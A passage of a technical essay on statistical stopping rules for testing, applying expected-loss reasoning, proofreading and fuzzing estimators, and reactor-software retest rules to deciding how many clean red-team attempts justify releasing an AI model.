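The most serious objection to using expected loss is that the answer may depend on outcomes that nobody can estimate. Suppose K is $1 billion, except for a one in 10,000 chance that it is $100 trillion. The mean of K is then about $11 billion, and the clean run needed under the uniform prior rises from 999 attempts to about 11,000. If the chance is one in 1,000, it rises to about 101,000. Red-team attempts provide no evidence about which of these chances is right.

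The upper tail of p is much less of a problem, because clean attempts shrink it. Under the uniform prior, after 999 clean attempts, the chance that p is above 1 percent is only about 1 in 23,000. Clean attempts don't change the tail of K. If the chance of a loss larger than x falls only in proportion to 1/x, or more slowly, the mean of K is infinite and the developer should never release.

One reply is that real losses have a limit. This helps if the tail is only moderately heavy. If the smallest loss is $10 million and the chance of exceeding x falls in proportion to 1/x, raising the limit from $1 trillion to $1 quadrillion increases the mean loss from about $125 million to $194 million. But if the chance falls in proportion to 1/√x, the same change increases the mean from about $6 billion to $200 billion, so the arbitrary limit determines the answer.

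Another reply is that holding the model back also carries some risk of catastrophe. If a rival will release a similar model anyway, much of the harm will happen whatever the developer does, and K should include only the harm that the developer's own release adds. This is logically correct but easy to abuse. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could let standards weaken across companies. If ten developers each leave out the harm that the other nine would cause anyway, none of them includes that harm in K.

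Murray and colleagues respond by proposing to model the tail separately. Their experts estimated uncertainty about average harm, not the full spread of outcomes, so the method probably understates heavy-tailed risks. The cyber report adds that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount to an expected value. This is sensible, but any limit they set on that probability is another ceiling.

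The objection seems right for failures that could plausibly cause mass death, because no clean run of realistic length can make up for not knowing the tail of K. It is much weaker for failures whose harm has a believable upper limit, such as bad refunds from a customer service agent, where the calculation is as reliable as its other inputs.

### The cost of holding

H also needs a value. Only the ratio of K to H matters, so setting H ten times too high shortens the clean run as much as setting K ten times too low.

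The two costs also fall on different people. The developer loses revenue if it holds the model, while the ransomware victim pays for a missed failure. Developers can therefore agree on every fact about the model and its attackers and still need different clean runs, because they count different people's losses. Under the uniform prior, a developer that counts all the harm sets K at $1 billion and needs 999 clean attempts. If it counts only the 1 percent of the harm that it expects to pay for through lawsuits and lost customers, K falls to $10 million and it needs 9. If it counts all the harm but also adds its customers' $9 million loss to the cost of delay, it needs 99.

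If the calculation includes the victims' losses, it should also include the customers' losses, but the developer has an obvious interest in a high estimate of the latter. An outsider can check that estimate only if the developer states K and H separately and says whose losses each includes.

H also grows while the team tests. If each month of delay costs $1 million and the team makes 10,000 attempts in three days, the delay raises the cost of each attempt from about $10 to about $20. If the attempts take ten days, the cost rises to about $43. The original campaign was worth starting only if each attempt cost less than about $31, so the slower team should hold the model without testing it.

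## Proofreading and fuzzing with an unknown number of faults

The release examples gave every failure the same rate p and usually ended the campaign at the first failure. In many real campaigns, the team logs each failure, the engineers repair it, and testing continues. The developer wants to know how many faults are left. Statisticians studied this question for misprints in printed text before software engineers studied it for faults in programs.

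Yang, Wackerly and Rosalsky proposed the basic proofreading model in 1982. A manuscript contains an unknown number of misprints, M. Each reading costs c and catches each remaining misprint independently with probability d. The printer corrects whatever the reader catches, and every misprint left at the end costs L. If n readings have caught S misprints in total, the loss from stopping is

n × c + (M − S) × L

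One more reading costs c and saves L for each misprint it catches. The one-step look-ahead rule therefore stops as soon as the next reading is expected to catch no more than c/L misprints. If a reading costs as much as two overlooked misprints, the publisher should pay for another only if that reading is expected to catch more than two.

### What the first reading says about the second

The expected catch depends on what the publisher believed about M before anyone read the manuscript. Suppose M has a Poisson distribution with a known mean λ, which is a natural choice when misprints can occur in many places but are unlikely in any one of them. A large first catch is evidence that the manuscript had more misprints than average, but the reader has also removed more of them. With a Poisson distribution, these two effects cancel exactly. Each extra misprint caught raises both the estimated original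 total and the number removed by one, so the expected number remaining stays the same.

After n readings, the number left is again Poisson, with mean λ(1 − d)ⁿ, however many the readers have caught. The publisher should therefore stop at the smallest n for which

λ × d × (1 − d)ⁿ ≤ c/L

The results of the readings don't appear in this formula, so the publisher can fix the number of readings before the first one starts.

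*Stopping rules for proofreading* (Ferguson and Hardwick, 1989) also treats a binomial model, in which each of the manuscript's W words is a misprint with known probability π. If each reading catches a given misprint with probability d, a word still unmarked after n readings is wrong with probability π(1 − d)ⁿ/(1 − π + π(1 − d)ⁿ). There are W − S such words, where S is the number of misprints found so far. In this model, finding many misprints is a reason to stop sooner, because fewer words remain that could be undetected misprints.

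A small example is a form with 20 entries, each with an even chance of being wrong. Each reading catches half the remaining errors on average and costs as much as two overlooked errors. The table compares this with two Poisson models in which the expected number of errors at the start is also 10. In the last model, the publisher doesn't know λ and gives it an exponential prior with mean 10.

| Belief about the errors | Expected catch of the second reading, if the first caught S | When the look-ahead rule stops |
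|---|---|---|
| Poisson, λ = 10 | 2.5 | After two readings |
| 20 entries, each wrong with probability ½ | (20 − S)/6 | After one reading if S is 8 or more, otherwise after two |
| Poisson, λ unknown | (S + 1)/2.4 | After one reading if S is 3 or less, otherwise after at least two |

Catching eight errors in the first round is a reason to stop in the binomial model, but to continue when λ is unknown. A red team facing a new model is closest to the last row, because nobody knows how many failures such a model usually has. The team should therefore normally extend its campaign if it finds many failures early.

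### When a signal to stop can be trusted

The look-ahead rule ended the release campaigns too early because one more attempt could be worthless even when a thousand more were not. In proofreading, the rule is often exactly right. For this, the problem must be monotone, a condition that *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* credits to Chow and Robbins. In a monotone problem, if the rule calls for stopping at one stage, it also calls for stopping at every later stage, whatever the later observations are.

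The proof works backward from a fixed limit on the number of readings. With one reading left, the rule compares the only two options, so it is right. With two left, if the rule calls for stopping now, it will also call for stopping after the next reading. The only alternative to consider is therefore reading once more and then stopping, which the rule already compares with stopping now. The same argument applies at each earlier stage. Without a limit, the theorem needs a further condition, which proofreading meets because further readings can never save more than M × L and M has a finite mean.

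The form with 20 entries is monotone. Each reading can only lower the number of unmarked entries and the chance that any one of them is wrong, so the expected catch never rises. If the first reading catches eight errors, the expected catch of the second is exactly two and the rule stops. If the publisher paid for the second reading anyway, the expected catch of the third would be at most 1.2. The argument still holds if readers get worse with each reading. It can fail if a better reader comes later, because a student's reading may not be worth its price even though the expert's reading after it would be.

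With λ unknown, the problem is not monotone. If the first reading catches three errors, the rule is to stop, but a second reading that caught ten or more would make a third worthwhile. The chance of this is only about 1 in 1,800, so the publisher loses almost nothing by following the rule. The release decision is much further from monotone, because the rule is to stop after 100 clean attempts but to continue after 999.

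### Misprints that are hard to find

The model also assumes that every misprint is equally easy to catch. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, objected that most readers spot "hte" far more easily than a misspelt German journal title or a wrong equation number. If d varies between misprints, the easy ones are caught first and those left are mostly hard. A publisher who uses the average d for every reading will therefore always underestimate how many misprints remain after two or more readings.

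Suppose a manuscript has 100 misprints on average, of which 80 are easy (d = 0.9) and 20 are hard (d = 0.15). The average d is 0.75. The next table compares the truth with what a publisher would expect if every misprint had d = 0.75.

| Readings so far | Misprints left, if all had d = 0.75 | Misprints left, two classes | Next catch, if all had d = 0.75 | Next catch, two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
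| 1 | 25 | 25 | 18.8 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 15.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 10.4 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 7 | 0.01 | 6.4 | 0.005 | 0.96 |

If a reading costs the same as one overlooked misprint, the publisher who assumes a single d stops after four readings and believes the text is almost clean. In fact about ten misprints remain, 27 times as many as expected. Tierney found errors of the same size with a smooth spread of d. With an average of 0.9 and a standard deviation of about 0.10, four readings leave 22 times as many misprints as the constant model predicts. (The published table gives that standard deviation as 0.05, but the parameters beside it imply 0.10.)

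The correct rule averages over the spread of d and stops at the smallest n for which λ × E[d(1 − d)ⁿ] ≤ c/L, which is seven readings in the example. But the total loss, counted in overlooked misprints, falls only from 14.4 to 13.4, because each extra reading catches few of the hard-to-spot misprints. The harm here comes mainly from believing the text is clean, since stopping at the wrong time adds little to the loss.

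That changes if the hard misprints are also the expensive ones. Ferguson and Hardwick extended the model to misprints that differ in detection probability and cost. If each hard misprint costs ten times as much as an easy one, the publisher should pay for 21 readings, at a total cost of about 28. A publisher who used the average d and the average cost would still stop after four and lose about 108. Red teams should probably expect this pattern, since developers train hardest against the most harmful failures, and those that remain after training are likely to be hard to trigger.

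Comparing two independent readers doesn't solve the problem either. If one reader catches A misprints, another catches B, and C of these are the same, Pólya's formula estimates that (A − C)(B − C)/C remain. In the two-class example, each reader would catch about 75 and they would share about 65, which gives an estimate of 1.5 when 15 actually remain. The estimate is too low because both readers catch the easy misprints and miss the hard ones, so their lists overlap heavily. Two red teams that work from the same list of known attacks would underestimate the remaining faults for the same reason.

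Volunteers at Distributed Proofreaders, a website that proofreads scanned books, considered using Ferguson and Hardwick's rule to decide when a page was finished. The site's *Confidence in Page Algorithm* reports strong evidence that d is not constant. Readers caught a smaller share of the errors on pages with few errors, either because the remaining errors were harder to spot or because the readers got bored. If boredom was the cause, the wiki suggests planting extra errors to keep readers alert. A red team could plant known failures to test its judge.

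The volunteers also measured both the effort of another reading and the harm from a missed error in people's time. They estimated that complaining about a published mistake, answering the complaint and correcting the file takes about 47 minutes in total. At 0.4 seconds a word, a reader could check about 7,050 words in that time, so another reading is worthwhile as long as it catches at least one error in every 7,050 words. The estimates are anecdotal, but few red teams have an equally good estimate of the harm from a missed failure.

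Tierney recommended sorting errors into types with roughly equal d and counting each type separately, but admitted that results are harder to derive when the spread of d is unknown. Tierney added that the same warning applies to debugging programs.

### Counting what has appeared only once

A fuzzer is software that tests a program by generating inputs, often thousands per second, and watching for crashes. The tester usually has no good estimate of how many bugs the program has or how easily an input triggers one, so the proofreading formulas are of little use.

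*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* also covers a problem from Rasmussen and Starr that is closer to red-teaming. An observer pays for each animal sampled and earns a reward for each new species. If the reward doesn't grow with the number of species already seen, the look-ahead rule is to stop when the probability of a new species times the reward is at most the cost of one observation. This rule is optimal if the observer knows how common each species is or has a Dirichlet prior (a version of the Beta for more than two outcomes), but it isn't optimal for every prior. To apply it, the observer needs only the probability, at each stage, that the next animal belongs to a new species.

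*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied this idea to software. It treats each input as an animal whose species is the type of behaviour it produces, such as the path it takes through the code. The discovery probability is the chance that the next input produces a new type of behaviour. If no input has crashed the program yet, a crash would be a new type, so the discovery probability is an upper bound on the residual risk, which is the chance that the next input reveals a bug.

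The Good-Turing estimate of the discovery probability is

number of types seen exactly once / number of tests run

This works because the tests that would each have been a discovery if run last are those whose type appears exactly once in the sample. Their share is therefore a fair estimate of how often a last test discovers something. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the estimate while breaking German naval codes. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* checks it on a simulated version of their problem, in which 802 keys appeared exactly once in 2,000 messages. The estimated chance of a new key was 40.1 percent, and 41.2 percent of the next 1,000 messages had one.

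Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL on an image-processing library for a week. After 12 hours, it had tried 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path was about 1 in 142,000. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimated chance had fallen to about 1 in 1.3 million. The expected wait for a new path had grown from a minute and a half to about 15 minutes.

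The fuzzer's own display gave the opposite impression. After 12 hours, it showed that the last new path had been found 18 minutes earlier; after 24 hours, only 31 seconds earlier. The time since the last discovery depends on a single event, unlike the Good-Turing estimate, which uses data from the whole campaign.

No input crashed the library during the week. With the uniform prior from the release examples, 124.8 million clean tests would put the chance of a crash on the next input at about 1 in 125 million, 95 times lower than the Good-Turing bound. The bound doesn't require a prior, but it is much higher because it treats every undiscovered path as a possible crash, and most of them won't crash.

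Estimates of how many types remain are less dependable. Böhme used a formula that adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of paths already seen, where f₁ is the number of paths seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice. The estimated total was about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24. AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the 24-hour estimate was too low.

Any such estimate also applies only to the procedure that produced it. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the estimate covers an attacker who has no more resources than the tester and whose fuzzer is no more efficient.

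### A fuzzer that learns

Good-Turing estimation assumes that every test comes from the same distribution. This is true of a blackbox fuzzer, which ignores its earlier results when it creates new inputs. Most modern fuzzers are greybox. They save each input that reaches new code and create later inputs by altering the saved ones, so each discovery changes the distribution of later tests. Researchers call the resulting estimation error adaptive bias.

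Suppose a greybox fuzzer has tried a million inputs and ten paths have appeared exactly once, so the estimated discovery probability is 1 in 100,000. The next input reaches an unexplored part of the program. The fuzzer saves it and derives half of its later inputs from it, and 1 in 100 of those reach new code. The discovery probability is now at least 1 in 200, but the estimate has barely changed because it still averages over a million tests that the fuzzer would no longer run. The estimate is too low by a factor of more than 400.

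Böhme's 2018 experiments on six programs found only a modest bias from this effect. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing systematically and substantially underestimate the risk. A campaign might have to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the risk level they estimate. The later finding deserves more weight because the study was designed to examine the bias, and because underestimating the risk can lead a team to stop too early.

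They proposed two kinds of estimator to correct for it. The Reset estimator counts the types seen once since the fuzzer last saved a new input, or since it saved the last few. The Mean Local estimator makes an estimate for each saved input and averages them, weighted by how often the fuzzer picks each input. In their experiments, the Mean Local estimator did best, and the Reset estimator's estimates were sometimes too low.

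Adaptive bias also complicates the forecasts a tester needs to stop for futility. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, consider a tester who will stop when new code turns up too slowly, for example at fewer than ten new branches in 15 minutes. They shuffle the tests within stretches of the campaign so that the order no longer matters, estimate the discovery rate in each stretch, and extend the trend. On four of five programs, the error was at most a tenth of that from an existing method that ignores the bias.

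### Discoveries that arrive together

The Good-Turing estimate can also be far too high. Testers often count blocks of code instead of whole paths, and one input can reach hundreds of new blocks. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, give an invented example in which four blocks have appeared once after 99 tests. The 100th test enters a long, rarely used branch, and the number of blocks seen once jumps to 1,021. The Good-Turing estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21. It now estimates how many new blocks the next test will reach rather than a probability, which can't exceed 1.

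The remedy is to count tests instead of blocks. The numerator becomes the number of tests that reached at least one block no other test reached. In the example, 3 of the 100 tests did, which gives 0.03. The idea comes from Ma and Chao's work on Chinese poetry, where many rare characters can occur together in one line.

Lee and Böhme presented the method at a conference in April 2026. They tested it on eight programs, with 20 runs of each, using a fuzzer with its learning switched off. They made estimates over 24 hours, then let the runs continue for another 24 to see what the fuzzer actually discovered. The method's median error was about a fifth of Good-Turing's.

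The difference matters most for the decision to stop. On the database program SQLite, the actual discovery probability fell below 1 in 1,000 after 6.4 minutes on average. The new estimate fell below that threshold after 7.2 minutes, and the Good-Turing estimate after 356 minutes. Across seven of the programs, the stopping time was typically off by 17 percent with the new estimator and 127 percent with Good-Turing. On the eighth, a network library where the fuzzer discovered very little, a tester relying on either estimator would have waited hundreds of times too long.

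They also ran four programs with bugs that the fuzzer could find within a day. The new estimate still overestimated the chance of finding a bug by a factor of roughly 40 to 350, compared with 120 to 3,600 for Good-Turing. A tester who stops when this estimate falls below a threshold will usually test for too long, which wastes money but is safer than stopping too early.

With learning switched back on, the errors were much larger. The table gives the average over the eight programs, measured on a logarithmic scale.

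| Estimator, greybox fuzzing | Typical error in the discovery probability |
|---|---|
| Reset | Too low by a factor of about 2,600 |
| Mean Local | Too high by a factor of about 70 |
| Mean Local, counting tests instead of blocks | Too high by a factor of about 33 |

The improved estimator was nearly right for SQLite but no better than the old one for a compression library, where both were several thousand times too high. A tester can use it as a cautious limit, but it is much too rough to use as p in an expected-loss calculation.

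### What would count as a type of failure

A red team using these methods has to decide when two failures count as the same, and that decision can greatly change the estimate. Suppose 1,000 attempts produce 20 failures. If every distinct transcript is its own type, all 20 types have appeared once and the estimate is 2 percent. It will stay near the attack success rate however long the team tests, because a language model rarely produces the same text twice. If the team groups the failures by method of attack, it might have six types, three of them seen once, for an estimate of 0.3 percent. If it groups them by harm, it might have two types, each seen several times, for an estimate of zero.

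A sensible rule is to put two failures in the same type if one repair would remove both and they would cause similar losses. This follows Tierney's advice fairly closely, since failures with the same cause are likely to be about equally hard to trigger. The rule is harder to apply to a language model than to a program, where an engineer can often point to the faulty line. Retraining a model to resist one trick may or may not stop a similar one, and the team might not find out until after the repair. The team should therefore write down its grouping before the campaign and also report the estimate for a finer and a coarser grouping.

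After a clean run, an estimate based on failures alone is zero. Fuzzing avoids this by counting harmless behaviour too. Böhme defined a type as a path plus whether the program crashed, so that a crash on a familiar path would still count as new. A red team could define a type as a method of attack plus the kind of response, such as a flat refusal, a refusal that gives away part of the answer, or full compliance. If 12 of these combinations have each appeared exactly once in 1,000 clean attempts, the chance that the next attempt shows something new, harmful or not, is about 1.2 percent.

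This limit is loose. In the release example with $1 billion of exposure, the developer breaks even at a rate of 0.1 percent, so it would need fewer than one such combination per thousand attempts before the limit alone could justify release. With the uniform prior, 999 clean attempts were enough. The developer could use the limit to avoid defending a prior, but it would need extra attempts and would have to defend the grouping instead.

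Red teams also learn during a campaign. A tester who sees a model half-comply will try variations on that prompt, much as a greybox fuzzer alters the inputs it has saved. Pooling those attempts with earlier refusals would make the estimated discovery probability too low, just when the team has found something promising. The team could make a separate estimate for each line of attack, as the Mean Local estimator does for each saved input. It could also reserve part of its budget for attempts drawn by a procedure that stays fixed throughout the campaign, and apply the Good-Turing estimate only to those.

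## Reactor protection software tested again after a failure

A software repair can add a new fault, whereas the proofreading models assume that correcting a misprint never adds another. Tests the program passed before a repair are therefore weaker evidence about the repaired program. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) considers this problem for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency.

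The reactor is unnamed, but the details fit Sizewell B in the UK. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) recounts that plant's history. The original target for the software was at most one failure in 10,000 demands, where a demand is a set of sensor readings that calls for a shutdown. Industry experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A simpler hardware system backed up the software, and a review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough. The regulator licensed the software mainly on the quality of its development and an extensive analysis of its code. The statistical test came later and supported the one in 1,000 claim.

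The testers had advantages that few red teams have. A simulator generated demands in realistic proportions. The utility company and the regulator accepted that it did, and that the testers could tell whether the software had handled each demand correctly. Real demands are rare and far apart, so it was reasonable to treat them as independent.

### Where the number comes from

The software had to show, with 99 percent confidence, that its failure probability p was below one in 1,000. With a uniform prior and n clean demands, the probability that p is above 0.001 is 0.999^(n+1). This falls to 0.01 when

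n + 1 = ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) = 4,602.9

so the test needs 4,602 clean demands. A classical statistician would ask how long a clean run must be to have at most a 1 percent chance of happening when p is exactly 0.001. The answer is 4,603. In practice, the testers asked for 5,000.

This test is hard to pass even for good software. A program that fails once in 10,000 demands, a tenth of the target failure rate, would still have a 37 percent chance of failing at least once in 4,602 demands.

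### The next test after a repair

The regulator would not accept software with a known fault, so after any failure the software had to be repaired and tested again. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and repeat the original test. This seemed cautious because the demands the software had handled before the failure would not count in its favor.

Littlewood and Wright object that repeating the same test after a fix ignores the failure. An early failure suggests that the software is poor or that its developers do poor work. Repeating the same test also lets any software pass eventually. Suppose a red team requires 300 attempts in a row without a failure and starts again after every patch. A model that fails on average once in 100 attempts has about a 5 percent chance of passing each test. Even if the patches fix nothing, it is more likely than not to pass within 14 tests.

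Their first rule keeps the same target but counts every demand since testing began. With one failure in N demands, the posterior probability that p is above 0.001 falls to 1 percent when

0.999^(N+1) + (N + 1) × 0.001 × 0.999^N ≤ 0.01

which takes 6,635 demands in total. The next test is therefore 6,635 minus the number already run. If the failure came on the first demand, the repaired software must handle 6,634 more without a failure. If it came on the 1,000th, the figure is 5,635, and if it came on the 4,602nd, only 2,033. A failure on the 2,033rd demand leaves the second test exactly as long as the first.

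The testers ran the demands in batches, for example all those for one kind of pipe break together. The calculation suited this because it uses only the totals. Since the order wasn't random, they couldn't draw a conclusion from a failure early in a batch and had to finish all 4,602 demands first. One failure would then require 2,033 more demands, and a second failure among those would require another 1,767. A red team that works through one category of attack at a time should also finish its list before counting failures.

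### Predicting failure-free operation

Like any ceiling with a confidence level, this target ignores how far above 0.001 p might be, so Littlewood and Wright think it would be rash to act as if p really were 0.001. They prefer to require a high probability that the software will handle its next n₀ demands without a failure. With a uniform prior, that probability is (N + 1)/(N + 1 + n₀) after N clean demands. After one failure in N demands, it is

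N(N + 1) / ((N + n₀)(N + n₀ + 1))

To compare the rules fairly, they choose settings that also require 4,602 failure-free demands at the start. One setting requires a 99.01 percent chance of handling the next 46 demands correctly. The table also gives the posterior probability, when the software passes, that the next demand fails.

| Failures so far | Total demands, bound on p | Chance that the next demand fails | Total demands, next 46 correct | Chance that the next demand fails |
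|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 1 in 4,604 | 4,602 | 1 in 4,604 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 1 in 3,319 | 9,229 | 1 in 4,616 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 1 in 2,801 | 13,855 | 1 in 4,619 |
| 9 | 18,778 | 1 in 1,878 | 46,239 | 1 in 4,624 |

The two rules diverge because the first fixes the 99th percentile of the posterior for p, while the second in effect fixes the posterior mean. The second rule does this because the chance of a failure in the next 46 demands is close to 46 times the mean. After j failures in N demands, the mean is (j + 1)/(N + 2), so each failure adds about 4,627 demands to the total that the second rule requires. With more failures and more demands, the posterior becomes narrower relative to its mean. The 99th percentile is about 4.6 times the mean after no failures, but only 1.9 times the mean after nine. The first rule therefore lets the mean rise, and each failure adds less testing than the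 one before.

Under the second rule, even a failure on the last demand of the first test makes the second test longer, at 4,627 demands. Littlewood and Wright prove that every later test is longer than the original one whenever n₀ is more than 1. They also describe each test as longer than the one before it, which is not always true. For example, if the first failure comes on the first demand, the second test is 9,228 demands long. If the software then fails on the last demand of that test, the third test is only 4,626 demands long.

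They recommend the second rule for safety-critical systems because the people who run a reactor want to know how it will perform, and because the rule always counts a failed test as evidence against the software. The first reason is strong, especially if losses grow in proportion to the number of failures. The second is less convincing, because it isn't obvious that software with 4,601 successful demands and one failure should need a longer test than untested software.

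### No credit for the repair

Both rules treat p as unchanged by the repair, even though it removed a fault. Littlewood and Wright defend this on the grounds that nobody knows how much that fault contributed to p. They cite a study by Adams, which found that faults in real software differ in frequency by several orders of magnitude and can be very rare. Removing a very rare fault would barely change p.

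This is probably too pessimistic on average, because random tests tend to find the most frequent faults first. If one fault causes 95 percent of failures, the first failure has a 95 percent chance of coming from it, and repairing it would remove most of the risk. But the testers can't tell from one failure whether the fault they found causes most failures, so giving no credit is a reasonable default.

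A more serious weakness, which they admit, is that a repair may introduce a worse fault. Running the failed case again easily reveals an unsuccessful repair, but a new fault elsewhere is harder to notice and could raise p by any amount. This concern was the original reason for treating repaired software as new. They assume in their rules that p stays the same throughout and leave a better model for later work.

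### A model retrained after a red-team finding

Such damage is a bigger worry for an AI model, because retraining can change behaviour unrelated to the failure that prompted it. A repair to ordinary software may change a few lines, and other engineers can check what those lines affect. The team also has to retest with new attempts, since a model may learn to refuse the prompts that exposed the failure and still comply with similar ones.

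In the release example with K at $1 billion and H at $1 million, releasing the model is better than holding it once the posterior mean of p, the failure rate, is below 0.1 percent. Suppose the first failure comes on attempt 1,900 and the developer retrains the model. If retraining left p unchanged, as Littlewood and Wright assume, release would become the better choice after 99 more clean attempts. The next table allows for a chance that retraining gave the model a new, unknown rate.

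| Chance that retraining gave the model a new rate | Clean attempts needed if every new rate is equally likely | Clean attempts needed for the least favourable new rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99 | 99 |
| 10% | 115 | 355 |
| 50% | 169 | 1,006 |

If every new rate is equally likely, most possible rates are so high that a few dozen attempts would expose them. The least favourable rates, between about one in 260 and one in 500, can go undetected through a few hundred attempts and still cause heavy losses. At even odds, a cautious team would need about 999 clean attempts, the number required for an entirely new model with a uniform prior, so the 1,899 clean attempts on the old version would not reduce the number needed.

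*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) studies the same question for driverless cars. In its example, an assessor starts out 90 percent sure that a car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers. After 69 million miles without a death, the assessor can be at least 95 percent sure that the car is no more dangerous than human drivers. The manufacturer then updates the software. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is only 99 percent sure, the new version needs another 19 million miles, and at 80 percent it needs 170 million.

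The second version of the car needs more than twice as much testing as the first did, even though it is probably no worse. The assessor had direct evidence that the first version was very safe, such as a simple backup system that engineers could verify, but has only an 80 percent belief that the second is no worse than the first. More miles on the old version can even reduce confidence in the new one, because they eventually favour the possibility that the old version was excellent and the new one is not.

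A developer can sometimes make "no worse" nearly certain by choosing a different repair. A filter that can only block the model's outputs cannot make it produce more harmful ones, although it may also block useful answers. The developer has a good case for counting all the earlier attempts if the filter is the only change, but a much weaker one after retraining.

A record of steady improvement doesn't show that the latest update, the one that matters for a release, made the system more reliable. Zhao and colleagues point out that a system can become more reliable on average while individual updates make it less reliable. A forecast based on the trend wouldn't reflect a bad update until the next failure.

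### A few constraints instead of a full prior

All of Littlewood and Wright's figures depend on a uniform prior, which they use mainly because a better one is hard to obtain. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor instead states only a few beliefs that the evidence can support, then uses whichever prior consistent with them gives the least favourable answer. Salako and Muhammad applied this method to a prediction about the next 46 demands to get the requirement of 46,861 clean demands cited in the release example.

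Bishop and colleagues introduced the method to examine an argument from the Sizewell B discussions. Some people were fairly confident that p was below one in 10,000, so they proposed claiming only one in 1,000 and treating that as the true figure. Before any testing, this works only if they are at least 99.91 percent confident that p is below one in 10,000, because the software might fail every time if they are wrong.

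Suppose an expert is 99 percent sure that p is no higher than 0.0005. The least favourable prior puts 99 percent of the probability at exactly 0.0005 and 1 percent on certain failure, so the worst-case expected failure rate is 0.0105. After only 50 clean demands, it falls to 0.000573. Further testing can never bring it below 0.0005, because the expert has given no reason to believe in a lower rate. If the expert also gives a 50 percent probability that the software has no faults, the worst case falls to 0.000189 after 1,000 clean demands.

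Suppose the developer can justify 90 percent confidence that p is at most one in 100,000, but no other prior belief about p. The red team then needs about 755 clean attempts to be 95 percent sure that p is below one in 1,000, compared with 2,994 under the uniform prior. If the developer can justify only 10 percent confidence, the team needs about 5,190. This method can therefore require less testing than the uniform prior if the developer has good evidence from other sources.

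Suppose the developer with the 90 percent belief also assumes that p is at least one in a billion. After one failure, the team needs about 14,600 attempts in total, compared with roughly 4,700 under the uniform prior. The total is higher because the developer hasn't ruled out that a good model would fail only once in a billion attempts. If a good model fails that rarely, the observed failure would be very unlikely, so it counts heavily against the belief that the model is good. If the developer can't justify any lower limit on p above zero, no number of attempts without a failure will restore the lost confidence.

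In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study a related case, a safety monitor in a driverless car that can fail by braking needlessly or by failing to brake. The assessor sets a lower limit on the total failure rate but not on the rate of each type. If the log shows which type occurred, a single failure permanently reduces the assessor's worst-case confidence to zero, because a good monitor might only ever fail in the other way. If the log records only that a failure occurred, the assessor can regain confidence after more operation without failures. The assessor can therefore reach a more optimistic conclusion from the less informative log. A red team that records only whether an attempt succeeded could be misled in the same way. One that sorts failures by severity would need a defensible minimum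 rate for each class, which is hard to find for something like weapons advice.

The least favourable prior also depends on the quantity being calculated. Zhao and colleagues show that the worst prior for confidence in a limit on p differs from the worst prior for the expected value of p, and that swapping them gives answers that are too optimistic. An expected-loss rule needs the expected value, so a team can't reuse the prior from a confidence calculation.

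### When a clean run stops helping

Salako and Zhao found that slight doubt about whether tests are independent can make confidence rise with the first clean tests and later fall towards zero. Their model has two unknowns, the failure probability p and the probability λ that one failure follows another. If λ equals p, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so software with a failure probability of p passes any number of tests with probability 1 − p.

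Suppose the software's true failure rate is either one in 100,000 with independent tests, or just over one in 10,000 with λ equal to 1. The better software has about a 37 percent chance of passing 100,000 tests without a failure and almost no chance of passing a million. The worse software has a 99.99 percent chance of passing either number. A long enough run without failures therefore makes the worse software the more probable of the two, even if the assessor thought it very unlikely at the start.

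Salako and Zhao (2023), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, showed that a small doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly weaken a reliability claim. After 100,000 tests without a failure, an assessor who was certain the tests were independent could be 99 percent confident that p was below 0.000047. A prior doubt of 0.35 percent about independence raised that limit to 0.1, more than 2,000 times as high.

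The result is much milder if the software may have no faults, as with a simple reactor protection system. Fault-free software passes a test of any length, so a long clean run can be explained by the absence of faults as well as by clustered failures. The assessor's confidence rises towards a ceiling of about θ/(θ + φ), where θ is the prior belief that the software is fault-free and φ is the prior belief that failures cluster. With θ at 70 percent and φ at 5 percent, the ceiling is 93 percent. An assessor who needs 95 percent confidence should not start the test, because no clean run would provide it. The assessor would first need better evidence that the software has no faults or that the tests are independent.

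A few failures can support more confidence than none. In the release example, a 5 percent chance that all the attempts were effectively the same prevented release after any clean run. One failure among the successes rules out this most pessimistic explanation, because such attempts would all have had the same result. Releasing is then better than holding after 1,999 attempts in total.

This holds only if the assessor's initial doubt was fairly small. Salako and Zhao find that the worst-case confidence is zero, however long testing continues, when isolated failures occur and the prior belief in clustering is at least as strong as the belief that the software meets its target. Their model also doesn't cover repairs made between tests. A red team that patches its model after every failure therefore has no ready-made rule that handles both clustering and repairs.

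### The price behind the target

Neither of Littlewood and Wright's rules includes the harm from a failure. The target of one in 1,000 came from what the rest of the plant's safety systems could tolerate, after someone had judged how safe the whole plant should be.

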